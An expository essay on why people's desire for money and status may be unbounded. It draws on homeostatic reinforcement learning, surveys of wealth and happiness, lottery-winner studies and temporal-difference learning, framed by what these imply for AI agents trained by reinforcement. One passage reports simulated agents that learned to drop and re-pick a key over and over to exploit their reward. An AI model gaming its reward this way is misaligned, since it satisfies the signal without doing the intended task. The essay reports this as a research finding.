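# Why people never have enough money or status: learned and evolved explanations, and what they imply for trained AI

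## What it means for a want to have no limit

People often keep pursuing money and status long after they have met their bodily needs. Hunger, by contrast, builds up until a meal removes it, and for some hours afterwards more food has little appeal. Satiation is this decline in desire for something as a person gets more of it, until at some amount the desire is gone. The decline is hard to see with money, and many people keep earning after they have bought everything they first wanted the money for.

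Two explanations could both be true. The first is that people learn to want money and status. In reinforcement learning, a creature or program learns to repeat whatever has brought it reward and to value anything that regularly leads to reward. Something that leads to many different rewards is then nearly always worth having. The second is evolutionary. Ancestors who wanted more than their neighbours had, or more than they had before, may have left more descendants, so that people now inherit wants that depend on comparison. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI agents by reinforcement, and those agents have no ancestors who competed for mates or rank. One argument concludes that only the learned mechanism should reappear in them, though each of its premises is open to dispute.

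### Reward, value and two ways of wanting

Reward is the signal that a learner is built to respond to, and it arrives at a given moment. Value is the future reward that the learner expects from a state or an object. The usual formula for the value of a state is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A hungry person who finds a coin may get no immediate reward from it, because they can't eat it, but the coin still has high value because it can buy lunch.

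Philosophers draw a related distinction between wanting something for what it brings (an instrumental want) and wanting it for its own sake (a terminal want). An instrumental want should be limited by the ends it serves and fade once they are met. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) separated the love of money as a means to "the enjoyments and realities of life" from the love of money as a possession, which he called a morbidity. He also retold a Lewis Carroll story about a tailor who comes to collect a debt. The debtor offers to double the sum if the tailor will wait another year, and the tailor agrees, every year until he dies. Each decision to wait makes sense if he wants the money to spend later, but together they look like the behaviour of someone who wants it for its own sake, and an observer could not easily tell which it was.

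Money has no biological significance of its own, so its power to motivate needs explaining. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) describes two possible explanations. People may use money as a tool for getting biologically relevant rewards. Or money may work like a drug, imitating the action of a natural incentive without delivering the benefit that made the incentive worth having.

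### Reward as the relief of a need

For bodily needs there is a precise account of why wanting stops. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that behaviour serves to reduce drives such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a definition of reward that a learning algorithm can use. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature, and give each one a set point, its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the present state h lies from the set points:

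D(h) = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, sᵢ is its set point, and m and n are constants that shape the curve. Homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

rₜ = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

Food rewards a hungry animal because it moves the animal's state towards the set point. The same food pushes a full animal past the set point, so drive rises and the reward is negative.

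Over three steps, these rewards add up to [D(h₀) − D(h₁)] + [D(h₁) − D(h₂)] + [D(h₂) − D(h₃)]. The middle terms cancel, leaving D(h₀) − D(h₃). For a sequence of any length, total reward equals starting drive minus final drive. Since drive cannot fall below zero, the total can never exceed the starting drive.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a reward of this kind to artificial agents that move around a small grid of rooms. Each agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. A need runs from 0 (fully met) to 1, and all three start at 0.5. Drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. This is the most satisfaction any agent can earn in an episode. If an agent sees five new views, each of which lowers the first need by 0.1, then, ignoring the growth of needs, the rewards are 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. These total 0.25,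 and further new views earn nothing.

Needs grow back in this set-up, but the cap still holds because their growth counts as negative reward. If the first need climbs from 0 to 0.5 again, the agent loses 0.25, and relieving the need a second time only makes up that loss. If the reward counted relief but ignored the need's return, the agent would gain another 0.25 every round, without limit.

Metoyer proved that discounting does not remove the cap either. Keramati and Gutkin need discounting because, without it, every path between the same two bodily states gives the same total reward, even one that passes through near-starvation. With discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point.

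Limiting what an agent can earn does not limit how much it does. When needs grew fast, some of Metoyer's agents learned to drop a key and pick it up again repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved one need. They would have seemed insatiable to anyone who judged by behaviour alone. Meanwhile, their other two needs rose to the maximum, and their discounted return averaged −0.936, far below the ceiling of 0.75.

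### Why money and status look like counterexamples

If all reward were relief of this kind, the value of money would have a limit too. In the three-need example, the worst possible state has every need at 1 and a drive of 3, while the best has a drive of 0. Owning a fortune of any size can therefore be worth at most 3 more to the agent than owning nothing. Once an agent could count on meeting its needs, extra coins would add nothing. People with secure fortunes who keep accumulating money seem to be a counterexample.

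Eating fits the theory only imperfectly. Weber, Yee and colleagues argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that the signal that sustains the reward of food arises inside the body during digestion, which suits an account based on internal state. But animals also drink saccharin water that does not nourish them, and people eat dessert when full. Keramati and Gutkin model rich food by adding a constant T to the reward of each portion, regardless of need. Their simulated agent overate and settled at a level above its set point, but it did stop, so there was still an upper limit on the amount. Total lifetime reward has no cap in this version, though, because every portion adds T and the return of hunger does not subtract it.

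Keramati and Gutkin treat money as a secondary reinforcer, which gains its pull by predicting rewards such as food. Status is harder to fit into their theory, which covers only rewards that have a regulatory system in the body and leaves social rewards as an open problem. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites newer evidence that the hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hunger and thirst, also tracks an animal's social state. But that evidence is about keeping social contact in balance, a need that company can meet, and doesn't show that there is a set point for rank.

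In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield make a bolder proposal. They suggest that people learn new set points, for financial stability or professional status as well as for food, and that reward is progress towards any of them. They concede that a set point for wealth seems "incongruous", since getting rich does not always blunt the desire to get richer. In support of the idea, they cite a brain-imaging study of gambling in which players had no reason to track their running total, yet activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, followed it. This is evidence that the brain keeps a tally, but it does not show that the brain has a target. They also admit that they do not know how people come by their goals. Because the theory allows a set point to be anywhere and to move, it fits both the miser and the person who retires at forty, so people's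 behaviour with money can't easily test it.

### Four meanings of "insatiable"

A want with "no limit" can mean several different conditions. We can roughly tell them apart by how the want changes when a person gets more.

An *always-open want* never goes away for long because some need is always unmet. In the original homeostatic model, an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) corrected this by letting the internal state drift whenever the agent is idle, so that it has to keep regulating itself. A want for money could be always open in this way, since rent is due every month. But each of the needs behind it has a limit, and a large enough reserve would cover them all.

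An *unbounded want* has no upper amount. However much of the thing a person has, they still want more, which is non-satiation in the strict sense. Always-open wants can add up to an unbounded want for money, but only if new things to want keep appearing and their cost doesn't dwindle. The economist Alfred Marshall held in *Principles of Economics* that "there is a limit to each separate want" but that the variety of wants is endless. If the variety were finite, some sum of money would cover all of it.

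A *receding want* has a target that rises with attainment. Someone who always wants a fifth more than they have will want 120 when they have 100, and 144 when they have 120. At each moment a definite amount would satisfy them, and a gift that brings them up to it does satisfy them until the target moves. Keramati and Gutkin mention a set point that adapts to experience as a possible explanation of drug tolerance, so a theory of relief can accommodate receding wants, but its set point is then no longer fixed.

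The last kind is the *want for rank*. If ten people each want to be the richest of the ten, nine of them will fail, and doubling everyone's wealth won't change that. Economists call a good positional when its worth to the owner depends on having more or better than others. The want for rank is insatiable for the group, though the person at the top may be content. Keynes described something close to this when he divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever other people's situation, and relative ones, which "may indeed be insatiable" because, he said, they rise with the general level. Other people's gains raise the target of such a need, whereas the target of a receding want rises with one's own gains. Both are comparative wants, meaning that satisfaction depends on a reference point.

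### Flattening utility and slackening effort

Economists often describe the limits of wanting with diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each further unit of a good adds less benefit than the one before. This does not imply that people will work less as they grow richer, or that an agent with such a utility curve will put less effort into getting more.

A flattening utility curve determines how someone chooses between gambles. Someone whose utility for money flattens will take a sure 50 over a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Homeostatic reward flattens in the same way as a need is met. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of energy, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. But a curve can keep flattening without ever becoming level. Logarithmic utility, for example, never stops rising, so an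 agent with it prefers more money to less at every amount.

How hard anyone works depends also on what the work costs them. Take a worker who chooses hours h at wage w, earns y = wh, and bears a cost of h²/2 in fatigue. The worker picks the h at which one more hour adds as much utility as it costs. Now raise the wage from 1 to 8, and compare three utility curves, all of which flatten:

| Utility of income y | Best hours at wage w | Hours at wage 1 | Hours at wage 8 |
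|---|---|---|---|
| 2√y | w^(1/3) | 1 | 2 |
| log y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/y | w^(−1/3) | 1 | 0.5 |

One worker doubles their hours, another keeps the same hours, and the one whose curve flattens fastest halves theirs. All three would still welcome more money. The scale of the curve also affects how long they work. Multiplying the logarithmic curve by four leaves every choice between gambles over money unchanged but raises the best number of hours from 1 to 2. If working were no burden, all three would work as long as they could.

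Keynes wrote that absolute needs would count as satisfied when people preferred to give their further energies to non-economic purposes, and he supposed that a society eight times richer might need only a fifteen-hour working week. Working weeks have not become that short. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains from then on. If so, long hours are weak evidence that people's wants have no limit, because many of the people working them never received the eightfold gain.

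People who work short hours may also still want more money. Juechems and Summerfield interpret a study of New York taxi drivers as showing a set point for wealth. The drivers tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount and then go home, even on days when customers were plentiful. But the set point may apply only to that day. A driver who has gone home early would presumably still pick up a banknote from the pavement, and he goes back to work the next morning.

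## Whether people really want money and status without limit

Researchers have used three methods to test whether people's desire for money has a limit. They have asked people how much money would be enough, compared how satisfied people feel at different incomes, and checked whether people who come into a fortune keep working. These methods measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same person. For example, someone may say ten million dollars would be enough, feel hardly better on reaching it than they did at five million, and still keep working.

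### How much people say would be enough

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. They chose one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the world's richest person at the time. Bain explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022) that every lottery had the same odds because people might otherwise have asked for less, thinking of the long hours, risk or crime a huge fortune might take. Anyone who wanted unlimited money should therefore have chosen $100 billion.

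Fewer than a quarter of people chose the top prize, according to Bain in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* In 86% of countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, and that very few people chose $1 billion but a significant number chose the top prize. Most people seem to have estimated what the life they had in mind would cost, while a minority took the most on offer.

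Both answers are hard to interpret. Someone who picked $10 million might still accept more. They may think a vast fortune would spoil their life, or they may have worked out what their ideal life would cost. Those who picked $100 billion may want money without limit, or they may want the rank of richest person alive. They were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, but most would still have spent it on themselves. Their stated values showed no greater concern for other people.

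A limit can also be too high to matter in practice. Ten million dollars is about 900 times the median yearly household income in the worldwide sample in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb, Tay and colleagues, 2018). Almost anyone who would stop wanting more money at that point will never reach it, so to an observer they will always seem to want more.

Economists who objected to the lottery study pointed to older work by Richard Easterlin, who used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. Interviewers had shown people a list of ten goods, such as a second car and a vacation home, and asked which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they owned, and that this gap stayed the same as incomes rose. That would be a receding want, whose target moves up as people get more. But when Bain and Bongiorno (2024),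 in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people, they found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

The list could produce some of that decline, because a person who owns nine of the ten goods can want at most one more, even if they also want things that aren't listed. Broader questions in the same surveys avoid this problem. Bain reports that only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. He adds that an economics editor who rejected the reanalysis wrote that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. If the editor is right, textbook statements about unlimited wants are more a modelling convenience than a finding about people.

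### Whether satisfaction keeps rising with income

The Gallup World Poll asks people to place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, analysed more than 1.5 million responses and found that, other things equal, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income:

S = a + 0.4 ln y

Here S is the ladder score, y is household income and a is everything else that affects the score. Doubling income adds 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28 points, whatever the starting income, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $500,000 to $1,000,000. Each further 0.28 points takes twice as many extra dollars as the last. Someone at 7 on the ladder with $50,000 a year would need almost eleven doublings to reach 10, which means an income of about $90 million a year. The formula puts no upper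 limit on S, but the ladder stops at 10, so the formula must fail at high enough incomes.

These figures compare different people, and contented people may earn more. But Oparina and colleagues note that their estimate before adding controls, about 0.4 points per doubling of income, is close to results from Chinese identical twins and Swedish lottery winners. This suggests money itself causes much of the difference in contentment.

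Jebb and colleagues used the same poll and found that satisfaction does stop rising with income. They fitted flexible curves to the answers of 1.7 million people and looked for an income beyond which the ladder score no longer improved.

| Region | Income where the score stops rising | Score at that income | Average score above it | Share of people above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $95,000 | 7.58 | 7.40 | 1.05% |
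| Northern America | $105,000 | 7.98 | 7.79 | 9.96% |
| Australia and New Zealand | $125,000 | 8.10 | 8.01 | 1.92% |
| East Asia | $110,000 | 7.04 | 6.61 | 1.30% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $35,000 | 7.57 | 7.41 | 1.06% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $40,000 | 6.04 | 6.06 | 0.33% |

The world figure rests on the richest one per cent of respondents, and the results can depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. For negative feelings in Western Europe, a curve with six joints put the stopping point at $95,000. Jebb and colleagues judged that this curve followed chance bumps in the data too closely, and a curve with four joints moved the point to $50,000. Ray reports in *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness* that where scores fell at high incomes, the researchers suspected heavier workloads and greater responsibility were the cause. If they are right, the work that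 brings in the money lowers the scores, and the money itself may still help.

A 2010 American study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that daily mood stopped improving with income above about $75,000 a year. It used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people already gave the happiest possible answer. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and asked "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Mood rose with the logarithm of income at the same rate above $80,000 as below it.

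The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness levelled off above $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. They suggest that more money doesn't relieve the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30%, mood rose faster above $100,000 than below it. All these effects are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

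The rise may continue among the very rich. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) compared his American sample with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129. According to CBS News, people earning about $30,000 or less rated their satisfaction at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, those earning about $500,000 at above 5, and the multimillionaires at close to 6. The larger group is the same size as the sample in a survey of millionaires in 17 countries, and the smaller is the same size as a group from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans. If these are the same people, differences between countries and decades could explain part of the gap in satisfaction.

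None of this measures wanting directly. A plateau at 7.6 out of 10 may mean that people have all they want, or that they want things money can't buy. People may even go on wanting money that no longer makes them feel better.

### How much more millionaires say they need

Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, came closer to measuring how much people want. They surveyed 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, who rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those below 10 then said how much more wealth they would need to move up one point, with options from 10% more to ten times as much. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was that no increase would change their happiness. Another 22.3% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18.4% said they would need 50% more.

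The survey also included a question about how much wealth it would take to reach a perfect 10, but only for people who had rated themselves 8 or lower and thought more money could help. Of these, 26.8% chose the largest option, ten times their current wealth. People with $10 million gave about the same spread of answers as people with $1 million.

These answers seem to fit the idea that people want more as they get richer, but the logarithmic curve predicts them too, because on that curve a one-point gain always requires multiplying present wealth by the same factor. The wording could also have affected the answers, since all the amounts offered were multiples or percentages.

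The happiness scores help to separate these explanations. Average happiness across the wealth groups ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03. Going from $1 million to $10 million takes more than three doublings, so if each doubling added one point, people with $10 million would be about three points happier than people with $1 million. People who expect a full point from doubling their money are probably wrong, and one possible reason is that their target moves as they approach it. Donnelly and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so they could not observe whether targets moved.

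Oparina and colleagues found that richer people within a country are more satisfied, but that economic growth in high-income countries between 2009 and 2019 was not significantly correlated with growth in average happiness. This may be because people compare their income with what they used to have, or with what others have. But eleven years is a short time to detect a link between growth and happiness, and the absence of one does not show which comparison people make.

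### Whether lottery winners stop working

Gallup found in 2013 that two-thirds of American workers said they would keep working after winning $10 million. Answering a question about imaginary money has no consequences, but many real winners do keep working. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed American lottery winners for *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*. Of the 185 winners whose answers they examined, 63% had stayed full time at the same company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*.

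But among British lottery winners of at least a million pounds, 59% gave up work straight away and only 19% carried on, according to research commissioned by the National Lottery and reported in The Independent's *New house, Audi, Jacuzzi (then back to work)*. A modest prize gives people much less reason to leave a job, so we can learn little about the effect of great wealth from studies that mix large and small winners.

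Tax and earnings records show that some lottery winners quit their jobs and others work less. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) found that each extra dollar of unearned income cut an American winner's household earnings from work by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less in tax on those earnings, so its spending rose by 60 cents. In Sweden, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) estimated that a dollar won at age 20 reduces a person's earnings over the rest of their life by 17 cents, and a dollar won at age 60 reduces them by 4 cents. IZA reports that Dutch winners of €100,000 earned only €1,770 a year less after three years, mostly because they worked shorter hours.

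People do earn less when they already have more. We would expect this if people want extra money less as they get richer, but it doesn't show that they ever stop wanting it. They could also earn less if each extra dollar mattered less to them than the last but always mattered somewhat. Staying in a job doesn't show that people want money without limit either, because they also work for company and purpose. Arvey and colleagues expected this, and asked lottery winners how important work was in their lives as well as how much they had won.

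### The top rank or enough respect

Someone who wants status may want the top rank, which only one person can hold, or a certain amount of respect, which all the members of a group can give one another.

Anderson, Willer and colleagues (2012) concluded from five studies in *The Origins of Deference* that everyone may want to be respected, but that people vary widely in how high they want to rank. Many preferred a middle or low position. People who thought they contributed less to a group preferred a lower rank in it, mainly because they believed the others expected them to take one.

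That evidence counts against a universal wish to be first, but it does not show how high people would climb if high rank had no drawbacks. People who claim a rank that others think they don't deserve can lose goodwill, so someone who expected resentment at the top had a reason to choose a lower rank even if they would have enjoyed the higher one. Bain and Bongiorno, by contrast, removed the effort and risk of getting rich by offering people a lottery.

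Money and status may also be hard to separate when it comes to great wealth. In the lottery study, people who chose $100 billion tended to value power and success more. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that millionaires may enjoy great wealth partly because it brings status, but their surveys could not test this.

### How many people have a want without limit

Only a minority of people seem to want money without any limit. The share who chose the top prize ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia. The true share may be lower, because some of these people may have wanted to rank first or to fund good causes, or higher, if others were too modest to choose the top prize.

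Countries differ greatly in how much money people say they want, and their level of economic development does not explain the differences. According to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*, most people in the United States wanted at least €95 million, while about half of people in Argentina, India and Russia would have been satisfied with €900,000 or less. Unlimited wants were more common in countries that are more accepting of inequality and put more weight on the group. Within countries, they were more common among the young and people in cities, but gender and education made no meaningful difference. Wants also change over time, and in the American surveys that Easterlin used, the share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s.

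Always-open wants are probably more widespread, since about two-thirds of Americans in those surveys lacked something they wanted from a list of only ten goods. The millionaires' answers are consistent with receding wants, but estimating what share of people have them would require following the same people as they grow richer. The evidence shows that many people do not seek the top rank, but not how many would take it if they had to give up nothing for it.

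An explanation of endless wanting therefore has to explain why a minority of people name no limit and why the majority name one far above the cost of food and shelter. It must also be consistent with the finding that a third of Americans in Easterlin's surveys wanted nothing more from the surveys' list.

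## How a means acquires value through learning

Nearly all adults want money but babies don't, so people must come to want it during their lives. The learned explanation is that some of their desire for the things money buys transfers to the money itself.

### Mill's money-lover and Allport's businessman

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy. Yet he observed that people often want to possess money more than they want to use it, and that this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. He concluded that association had turned money from a means to happiness into a part of happiness, so that merely having it makes a person happy. He thought power and fame could change in the same way, though they also seem to give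 some pleasure of their own from the start.

G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism* that if people desire money in and for itself, Mill can't also hold that pleasure is the only thing they desire. This objection matters more for Mill's ethics than for an account of learning, because possession has become rewarding whether the miser wants the coins or the pleasure of having them. Mill also allowed that people can keep doing something from habit after they no longer desire it, so someone who saves out of habit may not love money at all.

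In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He gave the example of a miser who perhaps learned thrift in dire need and becomes more miserly after the need has gone. Another example is a businessman who has long been financially secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to pursue his plans.

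The psychologist William McDougall had already objected to this kind of theory. If practice turned means into ends, he argued, people ought to have a passion for walking and getting dressed, which they practise to perfection. Allport replied that people are drawn to an activity for its own sake only while it is unfinished. People learning to drive are eager to do it, but once they are skilled, they drive to get somewhere. Scholars and craftsmen stay absorbed because their work is never complete.

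Making money might stay absorbing for the same reason, since no amount completes the task. But Allport's evidence about the miser and the businessman comes from everyday observation, and the businessman may care more about his company than his income. Neither Allport nor Mill explained how strong an acquired want should become, or how long it should last after its original purpose is gone.

### Why money depends little on any one need

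The psychologist B. F. Skinner offered a more specific theory in 1953. If a light regularly comes on just before a hungry pigeon gets food, the pigeon will learn to do things that turn on the light. The light has become a conditioned reinforcer, but it works only while the pigeon is hungry. A generalized reinforcer has been paired with several rewards, so it can work whenever the animal lacks any of them. Skinner's main example was money. Bread would be a weak incentive for a worker who had just eaten, but an employer can motivate workers with money without knowing what they lack.

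He applied the same idea to status. We often get other people's attention, approval or deference before they give us other things we want, so we learn to seek all three. He thought prestige reinforces behaviour only to the extent that it makes other people act in certain ways. If so, a person could have enough prestige without ranking above everyone else.

We can calculate how much difference generality makes. Suppose someone has n needs, each of which is open (in want of something) with probability 0.2 at any moment, independently of the others. All of them are closed with probability 0.8ⁿ, so at least one is open with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

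| Number of needs money can meet | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

A person with 20 needs that arise independently, each unmet one-fifth of the time, will almost always have a use for money. If one event, such as a good harvest, satisfied all the needs together, the chance of having a use for money would stay at 0.20 however many needs there were.

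This explains why a person would always want money, but not why they would want an unlimited amount. If each need takes one coin to meet, the person can never use more than 20 coins at once. Future needs make more coins useful, but discounting limits the value this adds. On average, four of the 20 needs are open at each step. If meeting a need gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an endless supply of coins is worth only 4/(1 − 0.99), or 400. As a fortune grows, its value approaches 400, so more coins eventually add almost nothing.

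In a stronger form of Skinner's theory, pairing something with several kinds of reward makes it more valuable than pairing it with one. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reports that experiments have given this "at best modest support". He has proposed instead that the number of settings matters, so money would be worth more to someone who uses it in several markets than to someone who uses it in one. Researchers have not yet tested this systematically. The calculation above does not depend on either claim, because it concerns how often money is useful, not how strongly people want it at any one time.

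### How a coin comes to carry the value of lunch

Reinforcement learning provides a step-by-step account of how value passes from a reward to whatever comes before it. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cover in their textbook. Each time the learner moves from one situation, s, to the next, s′, it corrects its estimate of what s is worth:

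V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of situation s, r is the reward received during the step, and γ is the discount factor. The part in brackets is the error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value the learner expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects each time.

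In a simple example, a child trades a coin for lunch every day and then eats the lunch. Eating gives a reward of 1, α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the coin and lunch both start with a value of 0. On the first day, the trade brings no reward and leads to a lunch whose value is still 0, so the coin's value stays at 0. Eating then raises the value of lunch to 0.1. On the second day, the trade leads to something worth 0.1, so the coin's value rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.0099. After 20 days, lunch has a value of 0.88 and the coin 0.60. After 50 days, lunch has a value of 0.99 and the coin 0.96.

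The coin's value approaches 0.99, the value of a lunch one step away. If the child now earns coins by doing chores, the chores will gain value from the coins in the same way.

If the coin buys lunch on half the days and a drink worth 0.6 on the others, its value will settle around 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.79. The child who has learned this number can tell from it that coins are good, but not whether they buy food or drink.

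### Stored value and planning

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan call this way of storing value "caching". They contrast it with planning, in which the learner keeps a map of what leads to what and uses it to look ahead and work out what each outcome would be worth. A planner who has just eaten can see that the coin leads to a lunch they don't want, but someone who relies on cached value will find the coin as attractive as before, because only new experience changes that value.

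Looking ahead takes time and memory, and small mistakes build up over a long chain of steps. A cached value is available immediately but can be out of date. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses both methods and follows whichever is more certain in the circumstances.

In experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters then made the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing it with illness. They tested the rats without giving them food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about it. Moderately trained rats pressed much less, as a planner would. Rats with long training on one lever and one food kept pressing. But when rats could earn two different foods by two different actions, they still responded to the change in a food's value, even after long training.

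These results have mixed implications for money. Spending it involves choosing among many outcomes, which seems to favour planning. Earning it usually comes many steps before any pleasure it brings, which seems to favour caching. Rigoli describes a study in which animals learned that a light signalled food and then that a tone signalled the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. People may similarly keep pursuing a salary after the things it buys have lost their value to them.

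The attractiveness of a learned signal can also change as soon as bodily need changes. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe an experiment in which a lever appeared before rats received a squirt of brine three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to keep as far from the lever as they could. Experimenters then gave them drugs that made them crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the brine again, even though a value cached from their earlier experience would still have been negative.

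Some methods fall between the two. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a learner that uses temporal differences to learn which situations tend to follow which, and combines this with each situation's current value. Such a learner would stop valuing the coin as soon as lunch lost its appeal, without planning each step.

A planner can also be slow to notice that a reward has lost its value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long experience, an animal may come to expect "something tasty" rather than a particular food, and keep expecting it after it no longer likes that food. Similarly, someone who thinks of a fortune as "good things to come" may keep wanting it without being able to name anything they would buy. An observer could easily mistake this vague planning for cached value.

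### Whether cached value explains the miser

Suppose a coin has a high cached value, and then everything it could buy becomes worthless to its owner. If the owner already knows this, spending the coin brings no reward and leads only to goods valued at 0. With α at 0.1, each exchange multiplies the coin's cached value by 0.9, so the value halves after about seven exchanges. If the owner also has to unlearn the value of the goods, halving takes about 17 exchanges.

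The coin's learned value falls much more slowly if the learner keeps it. The learner still has the coin at the next step, so the error is 0.99V − V, or −0.01V. The learner corrects a tenth of that error, so the value falls by a thousandth per step and takes about 700 steps to halve. Rigoli describes rats that behaved similarly. They had learned to press a lever for food when hungry, and some of them then ate until they were full. While the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it produced food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials, because they could now find out that they didn't want the food.

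This may explain hoarding. A learner who finds that goods are worthless, but still assigns coins a high cached value, will prefer to keep the coins and so miss the exchanges that would correct that value.

How long this could last depends on how much time a step represents. If a step is a day, 700 steps is nearly two years. But a daily discount factor of 0.99 implies extreme impatience, since it makes a reward a year away worth less than 3% of one today. For someone who discounts rewards by 5% a year and updates once a day at the same learning rate, the coins' learned value would take about 135 years to fall by half, which is longer than a human lifetime.

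The model still fits real misers badly. Skinner said that a miser may starve rather than give up his money, but in the lunch example, lunch is always worth slightly more than the coin that buys it, so a hungry learner would spend. Mill's money-lover wants money more as his other desires weaken, whereas the cached value of an unspent coin can only fall. The model also doesn't explain why anyone would want a larger hoard. A learner who can tell a pile of 1,000 coins from a pile of 2,000 will value each by the rewards it is likely to bring, and the two values will be almost the same if needs are limited. A learner who gave every coin the same value, whatever the size of the pile, would keep wanting more, but only because they failed to notice the difference between piles.

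Fear may explain some misers better. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, B. F. Skinner suggests that much compulsive behaviour takes the form of avoiding something unpleasant that is no longer there. Someone who was once poor may avoid spending, and so never find out that spending a little would do no harm. Planning may also make some people less prone to habits of this kind. The human study *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* links planning to weaker habit formation, which could help explain why the same experience of poverty makes misers of only some people.

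### What it takes for money to become an end

Learning could leave money with three kinds of value, which are easy to confuse because each can make a person keep earning.

The *conditional value* of money depends on what its owner can still use it for. A planner's estimate of that value changes as soon as the owner's needs change, while a cached value adjusts after enough exchanges. Conditional value can last a lifetime if the owner's needs last that long.

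*Leftover value* is the value a means keeps for a time after the reason for valuing it has gone. It arises whenever cached value is slow to update after a change, and in a hoarder the delay could be very long.

With *value for its own sake*, having or getting money is itself a reward. In the temporal-difference rule, r would have to be above zero even when the coin buys nothing. A small reward would be enough to sustain the coin's value. If holding a coin gave a reward of 0.01 at each step, its value would stay at 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1, for as long as the learner held it. If every coin added another 0.01 per step, 1,000 coins would be worth 1,000, and more coins would always add value. Generality and caching don't produce this kind of unbounded want when needs are limited.

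Standard value learning produces conditional value and leftover value. It can't make money valuable for its own sake, because it changes the learner's estimates of future reward without changing the reward itself. Some further process would have to make money itself a reward.

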